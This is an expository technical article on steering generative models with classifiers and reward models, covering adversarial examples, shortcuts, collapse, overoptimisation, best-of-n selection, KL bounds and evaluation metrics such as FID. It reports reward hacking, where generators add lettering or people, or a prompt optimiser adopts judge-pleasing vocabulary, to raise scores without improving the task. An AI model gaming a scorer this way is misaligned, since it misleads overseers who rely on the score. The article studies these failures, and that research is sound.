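# Whether a high classifier score means that a steered generative model produced the intended attribute

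## What steering with a classifier is, and what a high score can mean

Classifier steering controls a generative model, a program that has learned from many examples to produce new ones of the same kind, such as pictures, sentences or molecules. A second learned program, the steering classifier, takes an output and returns a score, usually representing the probability that the output has an attribute the user wants, such as showing a given breed of dog, being non-toxic or binding a protein. An algorithm then pushes the generative model towards outputs with high scores. Steering is useful because one general-purpose generator (the base model) can serve many purposes, and a classifier usually takes fewer resources to train than a generator.

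A picture can get a high score without showing the intended attribute, though, as happened in an early large-scale trial. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) used a classifier to steer an image generator trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The generator was unconditional, meaning that it took no instruction about which class to draw. At guidance scale 1, which neither amplifies nor weakens the classifier's influence, the classifier gave the finished pictures a probability of around 50% for the intended class, compared with 0.1% for an even guess among 1,000 classes. But when Dhariwal and Nichol looked at the pictures, they did not see the intended class. It appeared only after they increased the classifier's influence.

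### Gradients, noise and adversarial examples

A classifier receives a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels as a list of 196,608 numbers, three per pixel, and turns the list into a probability for each class. Because this arithmetic is differentiable, one can compute the classifier's input gradient, which gives, for each number in the list, how fast the log-probability of a chosen class changes as that number increases. Steering by gradients uses the input gradient to change the picture while keeping the classifier's weights fixed, unlike training, which uses gradients to adjust the weights on fixed pictures.

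Dhariwal and Nichol's generator was a diffusion model. To train one, engineers add random noise to real pictures, from a little to so much that almost nothing else remains, and a network learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise, x_T, uses the network's prediction to draw a slightly cleaner version, x_{T−1}, and repeats until it reaches a finished picture, x_0. Dhariwal and Nichol normally used 250 steps for ImageNet, so each picture passed through many partly noised versions.

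Each step draws from a bell curve whose mean μ and variance Σ depend on the current noisy picture x_t. Classifier guidance moves the mean before the draw, to

μ + s Σ ∇ log p(y|x_t)

where ∇ log p(y|x_t) is the input gradient for the wanted class y and s is the guidance scale. At every step, then, the picture gets a little cleaner and also takes a nudge in the direction that raises the score. This only works if the classifier can cope with half-noised pictures, and Dhariwal and Nichol trained theirs on such pictures, which makes it a noise-aware classifier. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, tried the alternative. They trained a classifier on clean photographs of faces, and its accuracy fell to random guessing before the noising process had run a quarter of its course.

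Attackers use the same gradient to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong with high confidence. In the standard illustration, as OpenAI describes it, adding a small calculated perturbation to a picture of a panda makes the classifier confidently label it a gibbon. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who made the demonstration, explain it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* using a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. No single pixel changes by more than ε, but n is in the hundreds of thousands, so the total can change a lot. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work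 on them.

### What Bayes' rule promises

Guidance looks alarmingly like an attack on this description. What is supposed to keep it honest is the generator. Write x for an output and y for the attribute. Bayes' rule, without its normalising constant, is

p(x|y) ∝ p(x) p(y|x)

The left side is the distribution of outputs that have the attribute, which is what the user wants. On the right, p(x) is how likely the base model is to produce x, and p(y|x) is the classifier's probability that x has the attribute. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) treats the two factors as experts, each of which imposes a soft constraint. The p(y|x) expert constrains the picture to be classified as, say, a cardoon (a thistle-like plant), while the p(x) expert keeps the search among pictures that look real. The paper warns that without p(x), the search may end in "fooling" examples,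 which have a high p(y|x) but which nobody can recognise.

If both factors were exact, every steered output would have the attribute, and steering would not reduce the variety among such outputs. Suppose the base model draws a corgi once in 1,000 pictures, and the classifier returns exactly 1 for corgis and 0 for everything else. Multiplying the base model's probabilities by the classifier's scores removes every picture without a corgi and leaves puppies, close-ups and distant shots of corgis as common relative to one another as before. The attribute rate (the share of steered outputs that really have the attribute) would be 100%.

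In practice both factors are learned approximations. Guidance uses the classifier's gradient, and *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) shows that low classification error does not guarantee a gradient in the right direction. The step-by-step version of Bayes' rule also assumes something about how noise behaves once the class is known, and Zhao and Schwing (2025) found in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* that this assumption does not hold in general. Their simplest test used data on a line, in two tight clusters around −1 and +1. With a linear classifier at scale 1, a nontrivial portion of the samples meant for one cluster landed in the other. Using a more flexible classifier with the same generator and starting noise produced quite different paths.

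### Where the score can enter

Guidance uses the classifier's score during sampling, and the guidance scale sets the steering strength. Guidance is used to generate images, and Vaeth and colleagues list protein and molecular design among its other uses.

In selection, the classifier scores a batch of finished candidates from the base model, and the user keeps the best or discards everything below a threshold. Zhao and Schwing cite work in which Razavi and colleagues used an ImageNet classifier to reject pictures that it could not recognise well. Selection needs no gradient and does not change the generator, so each output is one the base model could have produced without steering, though perhaps rarely. The steering strength is the number of candidates generated for each one kept.

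A generator can be steered during training by using the score to adjust its weights. *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (Odena, Olah and Shlens, 2017) does this with a GAN, a generator trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones. The discriminator also predicts the class of each image, and the generator's training objective rises when that prediction matches the class it was given. More recent work tends to use reinforcement learning, which needs only a number for each finished output. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as an action, assigns a reward once the image is finished, and adjusts the weights to make high-reward sequences of actions more likely. One of its rewards came from a model trained on 176,000 human ratings of images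 to predict aesthetic quality. A learned scorer of this kind is called a reward model. Its output need not be a probability, but it is used in the same way as a classifier and can go wrong in the same ways. Other reward models for images build on object detectors or on models that answer questions about an image.

Another way to steer is to leave the generator's weights and sampler unchanged and search over its inputs, where a longer search means stronger steering. Some generators turn a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. DGN-AM, an earlier method that Nguyen and colleagues reproduced and then tried to improve on, follows the classifier's gradient uphill through the generator to find a code whose picture scores highly. With a text-to-image model, one can similarly try many prompts and keep the wording whose pictures score best.

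These routes differ in how well they preserve p(x). Selection can only choose among samples the base model produces, while training can make the generator produce samples the base model would almost never produce, unless the objective constrains it.

### What a high score can mean

Ideally, a high score means that the attribute is present. For example, when Dhariwal and Nichol steered more strongly toward the class "Pembroke Welsh corgi", the classifier's probabilities approached 100% and the pictures showed corgis.

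A high score can also come from an adversarial sample, which lacks the attribute but scores well because of an error in the classifier. The clearest examples come from searches that use no generator to keep the samples realistic. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm that randomly mutated images and kept those that scored highest for each ImageNet class. Some of the resulting images looked like television static and others like abstract patterns. People could not recognise the objects in them, but the classifier classified them as familiar objects with over 99% confidence.

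Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, observe that guiding a diffusion model with a classifier can be interpreted as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier. Dhariwal and Nichol say that they could raise the guidance scale tenfold without obtaining adversarial examples. The two claims are compatible, because each guidance step changes the image as an attacker would, but an attacker has no diffusion model pulling the image back towards things that look like photographs, and usually attacks a classifier that is not noise-aware.

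A high score can also come from a shortcut, where the output has some other feature that tended to accompany the attribute in the classifier's training data. Black and colleagues rewarded an image model for agreement between the prompt and a description of the picture written by a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the image model began adding lettering. One picture had something like "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. This probably raised the score because the vision-language model also reads text in the pictures it describes. In a probably more typical case, reported in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the reward model gave higher scores to images with people in them, and the generator began adding people to scenes whose prompts had not asked for any.

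Shortcuts and adversarial samples overlap. The "baseball" among the pictures bred in 2014, for example, had red stitching on a white background but no ball, and could count as either. The distinction is still useful because a person can name a shortcut and look for it, which they can't do with a pattern of static.

Finally, the outputs may have the attribute but collapse onto a few stereotyped or damaged forms. When Nguyen and colleagues ran DGN-AM for the class "cardoon", it kept returning a close-up of a single plant against a green background, even from different random starting points. Every picture showed a cardoon, but the pictures closely resembled the training photographs that activated the classifier most and had little of the variety of cardoon photographs in general. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same problem in reward training, where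 models settle into the recurring styles, colours and templates that a human-preference reward scores highly. With rewards that check for particular objects, it reports that backgrounds go missing or become simpler.

### Why the score alone cannot tell these apart

Degeneration is the easiest case to settle. It is a property of a set of outputs, but the classifier scores each output separately, so a high average score can't rule it out. A thousand copies of one clear cardoon image have the same average score as a thousand different cardoon images of equal clarity. Odena and colleagues make a similar point about their own accuracy measure, on which a model that had memorised one example from each ImageNet class would do very well.

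A classifier can give very different individual outputs the same score. The more regular of the pictures bred in 2014 received a median confidence of 88%, similar to that for natural images. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested current reward models more directly in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They assembled 202 pairs of images, each pair generated from a single prompt. People judged one image in each pair clean, and the other had visible structural faults such as distorted objects. HPS, a widely used model of human preference, scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs and the faulty one higher in 94, which is barely better than chance. A reward built on an object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. The set is small and hand-picked, so the exact rates may not generalize, but optimizing a generator for these scores would do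 little to discourage the faults.

The meaning of a high score also depends on what the generator tends to produce, so knowing that the classifier is accurate on ordinary data doesn't help much. Suppose we select pictures that score above 0.99, using a classifier that gives such scores to 90% of real corgi pictures and, mistakenly, to one in 10,000 pictures of anything else. If the base model draws a corgi once in 1,000 pictures, about 90% of the selected pictures will be corgis. If it draws one only once in 100,000, the share drops to about 8%, even with the same classifier and threshold.

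Zhao and Schwing suggest that the pictures at scale 1 score 50% because they are ambiguous, not because the classifier was fooled. On their account, guidance at a low scale is too weak to move a sample out of the regions where classes overlap. This fits the fact that stronger guidance helped, which would be unlikely if the classifier had already been fooled. It fits less well with pictures that did not match the intended class when people looked at them, and Zhao and Schwing developed the explanation mainly on toy data. A score of 50% is consistent with either an ambiguous picture or a mistaken classifier.

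## Why the score can keep rising after the attribute rate falls

Dhariwal and Nichol's pictures showed the intended class only after they strengthened the steering by raising the guidance scale. But beyond a certain strength, the average score may keep rising while fewer of the outputs have the attribute, a stage called overoptimisation. Even a classifier that is wrong about only one output in a thousand is enough to cause this.

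### The tilted distribution

Let c(x) be the score of output x, a number between 0 and 1, with p(x) standing for the base model as before. Steering with strength s aims at the tilted distribution

p_s(x) ∝ p(x) c(x)^s

At s = 0, this distribution is the base model's, and at s = 1 it is given by Bayes' rule with the classifier's probability c as the second factor. Classifier guidance targets the same distribution, because s times the gradient of log c is the gradient of log c^s. Real samplers only approximate this distribution.

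If the base model produces two outputs equally often, and one scores 0.99 and the other 0.90, the higher-scoring one becomes 1.1^s times as common as the other, because the ratio of their scores is 1.1. That is 2.6 times as common at s = 10 and almost 14,000 times at s = 100. A larger s concentrates the distribution on the highest-scoring outputs, whether or not their scores are right.

### A worked example

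Suppose the base model produces three kinds of output. Genuine outputs, which have the attribute, make up 10% and score 0.90. Ordinary misses, which lack it, make up 89.9% and score 0.05. The remaining 0.1% also lack the attribute, but the classifier mistakenly scores them 0.99. With a cut-off at 0.5, the classifier labels 99.9% of these outputs correctly, which is excellent by most standards.

Steering at strength s multiplies each group's share by that group's score to the power s, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. At s = 10, before rescaling, the genuine outputs have weight 0.1 × 0.90^10 ≈ 0.0349, the errors 0.001 × 0.99^10 ≈ 0.0009, and the misses about 10^−13. The attribute rate is therefore 0.0349 / 0.0358, or 97.5%.

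| Steering strength s | Genuine (attribute rate) | Ordinary misses | Classifier errors | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 89.9% | 0.1% | 0.136 |
| 1 | 66.2% | 33.1% | 0.7% | 0.620 |
| 3.4 | 98.6% | 0.05% | 1.4% | 0.901 |
| 10 | 97.5% | under 0.01% | 2.5% | 0.902 |
| 50 | 46.0% | under 0.01% | 54.0% | 0.949 |
| 100 | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 99.3% | 0.989 |

At first, steering works as intended by replacing misses with genuine outputs. A genuine output scores 18 times as high as a miss, so each unit of s multiplies the odds of genuine against miss by 18. The misses have almost gone by s = 3.4, where the attribute rate peaks. After that, the score rises mainly because errors, which score 0.99, replace genuine outputs, which score 0.90. Each further unit of s increases the odds of error against genuine by a compounding 10%.

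The mean score never falls as s increases. Its rate of change with s equals the covariance of c and log c among the steered outputs, which can't be negative because log c increases with c. Someone watching only the score would see it rise from 0.90 to 0.95 to 0.99 and conclude that the steering was improving.

The example fits Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Among the base model's outputs that score above 0.5, 99% are genuine. At s = 100, nearly every output scores above 0.5 on the same classifier, but only 0.7% are genuine.

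### When the turn comes

Differentiating the attribute rate A(s) gives

dA/ds = A(s) × (log c_g − mean of log c at strength s)

where c_g is the score of a genuine output. More steering helps as long as genuine outputs score better than average on the log scale, and it hurts once the average has overtaken them. In the example the misses hold the average down at first. Once they are gone, the errors pull it above log 0.90, and the attribute rate starts to fall.

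The decline can be slow, and its pace depends on how rare the errors are and how much they outscore genuine outputs. Write q_e and q_g for the base model's frequencies of errors and genuine outputs, and c_e for the score of an error. At strength s there are (q_e/q_g)(c_e/c_g)^s errors for each genuine output, so errors draw level at

s* = log(q_g/q_e) / log(c_e/c_g)

Here s* is log 100 / log 1.1, or about 48. Making the errors ten times rarer raises s* only to about 72, because s* depends on the logarithm of their rarity. Cutting their score from 0.99 to 0.92 without making them rarer raises it to about 210. For a user who plans to steer hard, reducing the errors' score advantage can therefore help more than finding most of them.

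Neither number is easy to learn in advance. A tester who labelled 500 of this base model's outputs by hand would have a 61% chance of finding no errors.

### Cases without a turn

The attribute rate doesn't fall if all outputs that have the attribute score higher than all those that lack it. If the errors in the example had scored 0.85, steering would have removed them too, though more slowly than the misses, and the attribute rate would have climbed towards 100%. The scores don't have to be correct as probabilities, as long as they rank the outputs correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a score that equals the true quality plus a constant. Every value is wrong, but the output with the highest score still has the highest quality.

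Random noise in the score does not necessarily make the attribute rate fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out the case in which the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. For each unit the score rises, quality then rises on average by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real, so average quality still rises with the score, but more slowly.

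El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) adds a benign form, in which the measure stops being informative at the top of its range but the goal still reaches its maximum. Wahi reports something like the weak form in a production system where an automatic search revised a language model's prompt and another model judged the results. One revision raised the pass rate for the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary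 that the judge rated highly, but the system's precision in identifying defects, the task it was built for, did not change.

The attribute rate can also fall from the start if high-scoring errors are already common in the base model. Suppose 30% of its outputs have the attribute and score 0.90, and the other 70% are errors that score 0.99. With no low-scoring misses to remove, any steering lowers the attribute rate, to 28% at s = 1 and 14% at s = 10.

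Wahi computes both patterns for an imaginary generator with five possible outputs, whose average quality before steering is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the scorer overrates two rare, poor outputs, average quality rises to about 0.67 as tilting gets stronger, then falls to 0.40 at the greatest strength tried. When the scorer instead overrates the worst output, which makes up half of what the base model produces, average quality falls from the start.

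### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection keeps only the highest-scoring of n candidates. If errors have frequency q, the chance that at least one turns up among the n candidates is

1 − (1 − q)^n

and if errors outscore everything else, an error that turns up is an error selected. For q = 0.001 the chance is 1% with 10 candidates, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. A genuine output wins when the candidates include at least one genuine output and no errors, which in the worked example has probability 0.999^n − 0.899^n. The attribute rate therefore rises to 64.5% at n = 10 and peaks at 94.8% at n = 44. It falls to 90.5% at n = 100 and 36.8% at n = 1,000.

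This procedure uses only the rank of the scores, so the size of the errors' advantage doesn't matter. Errors scoring 0.901 would lower the attribute rate as much as errors scoring 0.99. Under the tilted distribution, by contrast, errors scoring 0.901 would not become as common as genuine outputs until s passed 4,000.

Searches over small numbers of pictures have done well. *Inference-Time Compute Scaling For Flow Matching* (2025) used up to eight times the usual sampling compute on ImageNet and chose pictures by the Inception Score, a measure based on one image classifier. Accuracy measured by a different model, DINO, also rose. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested best-of-n on ImageNet with the image models CLIP and DINO as classifiers, keeping the candidates with the highest raw score for the wanted class. More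 search improved the Inception Score, but the pictures became less varied and eventually collapsed onto a few types. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking" and attribute it partly to scoring each picture separately.

This resembles the repeated cardoon close-ups more than the failure in the worked example, but the tilted distribution can produce it too. In practice, genuine outputs don't all score 0.90, and weighting by a high power of the score favours the few that are easiest to recognise.

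### Divergence from the base model

How far has steering moved the generator? The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p_s ‖ p) = Σ p_s(x) log( p_s(x) / p(x) )

which is the average, over the steered outputs, of the log of how much more likely steering has made them. It is zero when nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. In the worked example it is 2.3 nats at s = 10, 4.1 at s = 50 and 6.8 at s = 100.

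KL divergence also explains why the tilted distribution turns up so often. Suppose we want a distribution q with a high average of log c but charge it 1/s for every nat of divergence from the base model. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) restates a short proof that p_s is the best choice. Rearranging the terms shows that

average of log c under q − (1/s) KL(q ‖ p) = −(1/s) KL(q ‖ p_s) + a constant

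and since a divergence is never negative, the right side is largest when q equals p_s. Training a generator on a reward with a KL penalty therefore has the same kind of target as steering during sampling. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) derives it for DiffusionNFT, a method for training diffusion models on rewards.

For best-of-n selection, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound, although much of the literature had treated it as exact. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Its divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, however large n gets, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable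 that n draws almost never repeat one. In the worked example, with outputs of each kind chosen at random within their kind, the bound at n = 1,000 is 5.9 nats and the true value is 4.6.

The bound grows so slowly that best-of-n stays fairly close to the base model even for large n, which rules out some failures. By Pinsker's inequality, which Wahi uses to limit how much a scorer's error can grow, the attribute rate can't differ from the base model's rate by more than √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.02 nats can therefore lower the attribute rate by at most 10 percentage points.

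Unfortunately, the attribute rate can't rise by more than 10 points either. Raising it from 10% to 100% requires a divergence of at least log 10, or 2.3 nats. At that divergence, Pinsker's limit is above 100 points and excludes nothing. A generator 2.3 nats from the base model could produce only genuine outputs, or 43% of its outputs could be classifier errors, even though the base model produces such errors only once in a thousand draws. Knowing only that a steered model stayed within 2.3 nats doesn't tell us which is the case.

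The steered model closer to the base model can also be the less safe of the two. In another of Wahi's examples, the base model has three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and the scorer overrates one of them. One set of permitted changes takes the model 0.28 nats from the base model but only moves probability away from the overrated output. Another takes it only 0.013 nats away but moves probability towards that output, and this produces the larger gap between score and quality. Staying close to a reference model gives even less protection if the reference is replaced after each round of training by the result of that round. The tilts then multiply, so five rounds at s = 10 aim at the same distribution as one at s = 50.

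A more extreme failure is possible when scores have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a scorer whose errors are heavy-tailed, so that enormous overestimates are rare but not exponentially rare. A generator can then raise the share of outputs scoring above some huge value t to about c/t, where c is any constant. This raises the average score by roughly c, while the generator's KL divergence from the base model shrinks towards zero as t grows. The average score can therefore be arbitrarily high even though the generator is almost identical to the base model and no better than it. The paper also proves that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty instead makes quality grow without limit, provided quality itself has no upper bound.

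Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models for text and mostly found none. They also searched one of the models deliberately for outputs that would exploit it and found little. Using the best sequence from that search for 1% of outputs would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by about 0.02. They add that the independence assumption probably fails in practice. A bounded score, such as a probability, rules out the catastrophic case, but the attribute rate can still fall while the score rises, as it does in the worked example, where no score exceeds 0.99.

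### Measured curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first systematic measurements of overoptimisation in 2022. They wanted to plot true quality against steering strength, but human judgements were too expensive to collect at every point, so they defined true quality as the score of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher in each. After setting aside 10% of the pairs for testing, they trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on such labels. They then steered a language model of the GPT-3 family towards high proxy scores, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

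The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves that fitted were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in gold score, and α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how quickly steering pays at first and β how strongly it later backfires. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at d = α/β, so four times the divergence of the peak wipes out the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, which makes the agreement more convincing than a fit after the fact.

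Larger proxies had smaller β. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger language model gained less from steering, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a comparable result, so the same number of nats does not represent the same amount of steering under both methods.

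The main weakness of the design is that the gold model is itself a learned scorer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may share errors, in which case the experiment would miss failures common to the proxy and the gold model. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want.

The exact shape of the curves is less certain than the fact that they turn downward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

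Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the dependence on data that Gao and colleagues could not pin down. They treat answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality. The best of N such draws exceeds the average by about √(2 log N) standard deviations, and M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so no method can use the data to find anything better than the best of those. Another argument caps the gain from a divergence of K nats at √(2K) standard deviations. Together they give a gain that grows roughly as

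√min(log M, K)

In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. If it holds generally, the useful divergence grows only with the logarithm of the data. When the amount of data limits the gain, doubling the attainable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, such as from a thousand to a trillion.

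*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives four shapes for true quality under best-of-n and related methods. Quality may rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover. The paper's theorem allows at most one turn for any bounded measure of quality, but that claim is too broad. Suppose the attribute is present only in outputs ranked by score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th. The attribute rate under best-of-n is then 0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n. It rises from 40% at n = 1 to 61% at n = 3, drops to about 5% near n = 45, and climbs back to 63% by n = 1,000. The curve can turn at most as many times as the frequency of the attribute changes direction along the ranking. The four shapes therefore cover every case only if that frequency changes direction no more than once,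 as it does in the worked example.

Khalaf and colleagues also offer HedgeTune, a method for finding the steering strength at which true quality peaks. It needs a sample of outputs with both the score and the true quality, because the score rises on both sides of the peak and cannot locate it alone. They tested HedgeTune on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, using 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Where quality rose and then fell, HedgeTune found the best strength. Where the reward model's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, the best choice was not to steer.

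## What fidelity and diversity metrics can and cannot detect

The steering score alone can't show when the attribute rate has peaked, so people who steer generators usually report other metrics too. Fidelity metrics measure how closely individual outputs resemble real data, and diversity metrics measure how much of the variety in real data the outputs cover. Most of these metrics can reveal damaged or repetitive outputs, but most don't account for what the user asked for, so a generator can score perfectly on them with an attribute rate of zero.

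These metrics usually rely on a trained network that reduces each picture to a shorter list of numbers, called features. A formula then compares the features of generated pictures with those of real ones. The most common choice of network is Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 2,048 features in the layer just before its class probabilities. The metrics rarely compare pixels, because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change most of its pixel values without changing what a viewer sees.

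### Inception Score

The Inception Score needs only generated pictures. Inception-v3 gives each picture x a probability p(y|x) for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and averaging these over the batch gives p(y). The score is

IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

Barratt and Sharma (2018) show in *A Note on the Inception Score* that the logarithm of the score equals H(y) − H(y|x), where x is a picture, y is the class the network predicts, and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. The score is therefore high when the network assigns a high probability to one class for each picture and the pictures together cover many classes. It ranges from 1 to 1,000.

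Blurred pictures and missing classes lower the Inception Score, as intended, but repetition within a class does not. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) points out that a generator with a single high-quality picture per class would maximise the score. Even 1,000 patterns of static would score the maximum of 1,000 if Inception-v3 assigned each one to a different class with complete confidence.

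Barratt and Sharma came close to this. For each class in turn, their "generator" took an image of random pixels, adjusted it 100 times along the network's gradient towards that class, and output the result. The images still looked like noise, but they scored 986.10, when the best published scores were around 10. When the starting images came from a GAN trained on small photographs, the score was 900.15, although the changes did not make them look more natural.

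Real data don't maximise the score either. Barratt and Sharma describe two overlapping classes on a line, centred at −1 and +1. A generator that produces only values far out on either side scores higher than the true distribution, because the classifier assigns each value to a class with near certainty. Image generators can outscore real photographs in the same way. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 232 for real ImageNet photographs and 399 for one of the paper's generators.

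The Inception Score is useless for evaluating steering towards a single class. If every picture is an unmistakable corgi, p(y|x) is the same as p(y), so the divergence between them is zero and the score is 1, the lowest possible.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which brings real data into the comparison. It reduces the Inception features of each set of pictures to their mean μ and covariance Σ. With r for real and g for generated,

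FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2) )

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better. If the features follow bell curves, FID is the smallest average squared distance that one would have to move the real features to turn them into the generated ones. Since they don't quite, *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes FID as a convenient proxy for such a distance.

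With a single feature, the formula reduces to

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 has lost half the spread, and its FID is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. A generator with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 has kept all the spread but is off-centre, and its FID is also 0.5² = 0.25. Someone who sees only the 0.25 can't tell collapse from shift.

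FID can also miss collapse completely. A generator that produces only −1 and +1, equally often, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its FID against the same bell curve is zero. With 2,048 features, 2,049 suitably chosen points can match any mean and covariance, so a generator that only repeated the same 2,049 pictures could in principle have an FID of zero, if pictures with those features exist.

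FID also requires many images because it estimates a covariance matrix, which has about two million distinct entries for 2,048 features. Researchers normally use tens of thousands of generated images. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) compared synthetic ImageNet images with real ones and found that FID clearly distinguished them only with more than 2,000 samples, while two other distances did so with fewer.

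Splitting FID into parts recovers some of the lost information, because it can separate a shift in the average from a loss of variance, which the total combines. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, divide the distance among the directions in feature space. They applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, with COCO photographs as the real data. One of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of the distance. It ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of single objects, and the generated pictures had shifted towards the simple end. Along another direction, related to brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor settings, the averages matched but the generated pictures had only 56% of the variance of the real ones.

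Lee and Kim observed that more denoising steps, like stronger guidance, improved a model's score on ImageReward, a model of human preference, but made FID worse. Between 15 and 50 steps, two thirds of the increase in FID lay along the simplicity direction. Lee and Kim take this as a reason not to use FID to judge the quality of single pictures. The increase is still useful to someone steering a model, because it reflects a drift towards plain scenes with one object. This drift resembles the simplified backgrounds that object-based rewards produce, and it may raise the scores given to single pictures.

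The same formula works on other kinds of data with features from another network. Protein FID uses features of protein structures and was intended to detect collapse onto a narrow range of structures that fold easily. Lee and Kim found that a single direction in feature space, related to structural regularity, accounted for most of the gap it measures. For video, the usual features come from a network trained to recognise actions, and the resulting distance barely increases when videos flicker.

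Kernel Inception Distance and CMMD avoid assuming bell curves by comparing the average similarity of pictures within each set with the average similarity between the sets. *CADMA* (2026) objects that CMMD still gives a single number, so when one model beats another, it is unclear whether fidelity, diversity or both improved.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed measuring the two qualities separately. Most people now use the version from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019), which draws a ball around every point in feature space, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Then

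precision = share of generated points inside at least one ball around a real point

recall = share of real points inside at least one ball around a generated point

Unrealistic outputs should lower precision, and missing variety should lower recall.

Suppose real corgi pictures form four equal, well-separated clusters: close-ups, distant shots, puppies and corgis in snow. A generator reproduces the close-ups faithfully and makes nothing else. Its precision is as high as a perfect generator's, because every output falls among real close-ups. Its recall can't exceed 25%, because no ball around a generated close-up reaches the other three clusters. This pattern, which the cardoon close-ups also show, can be correctly identified from precision and recall, whereas FID would give only a distance between the real and generated pictures.

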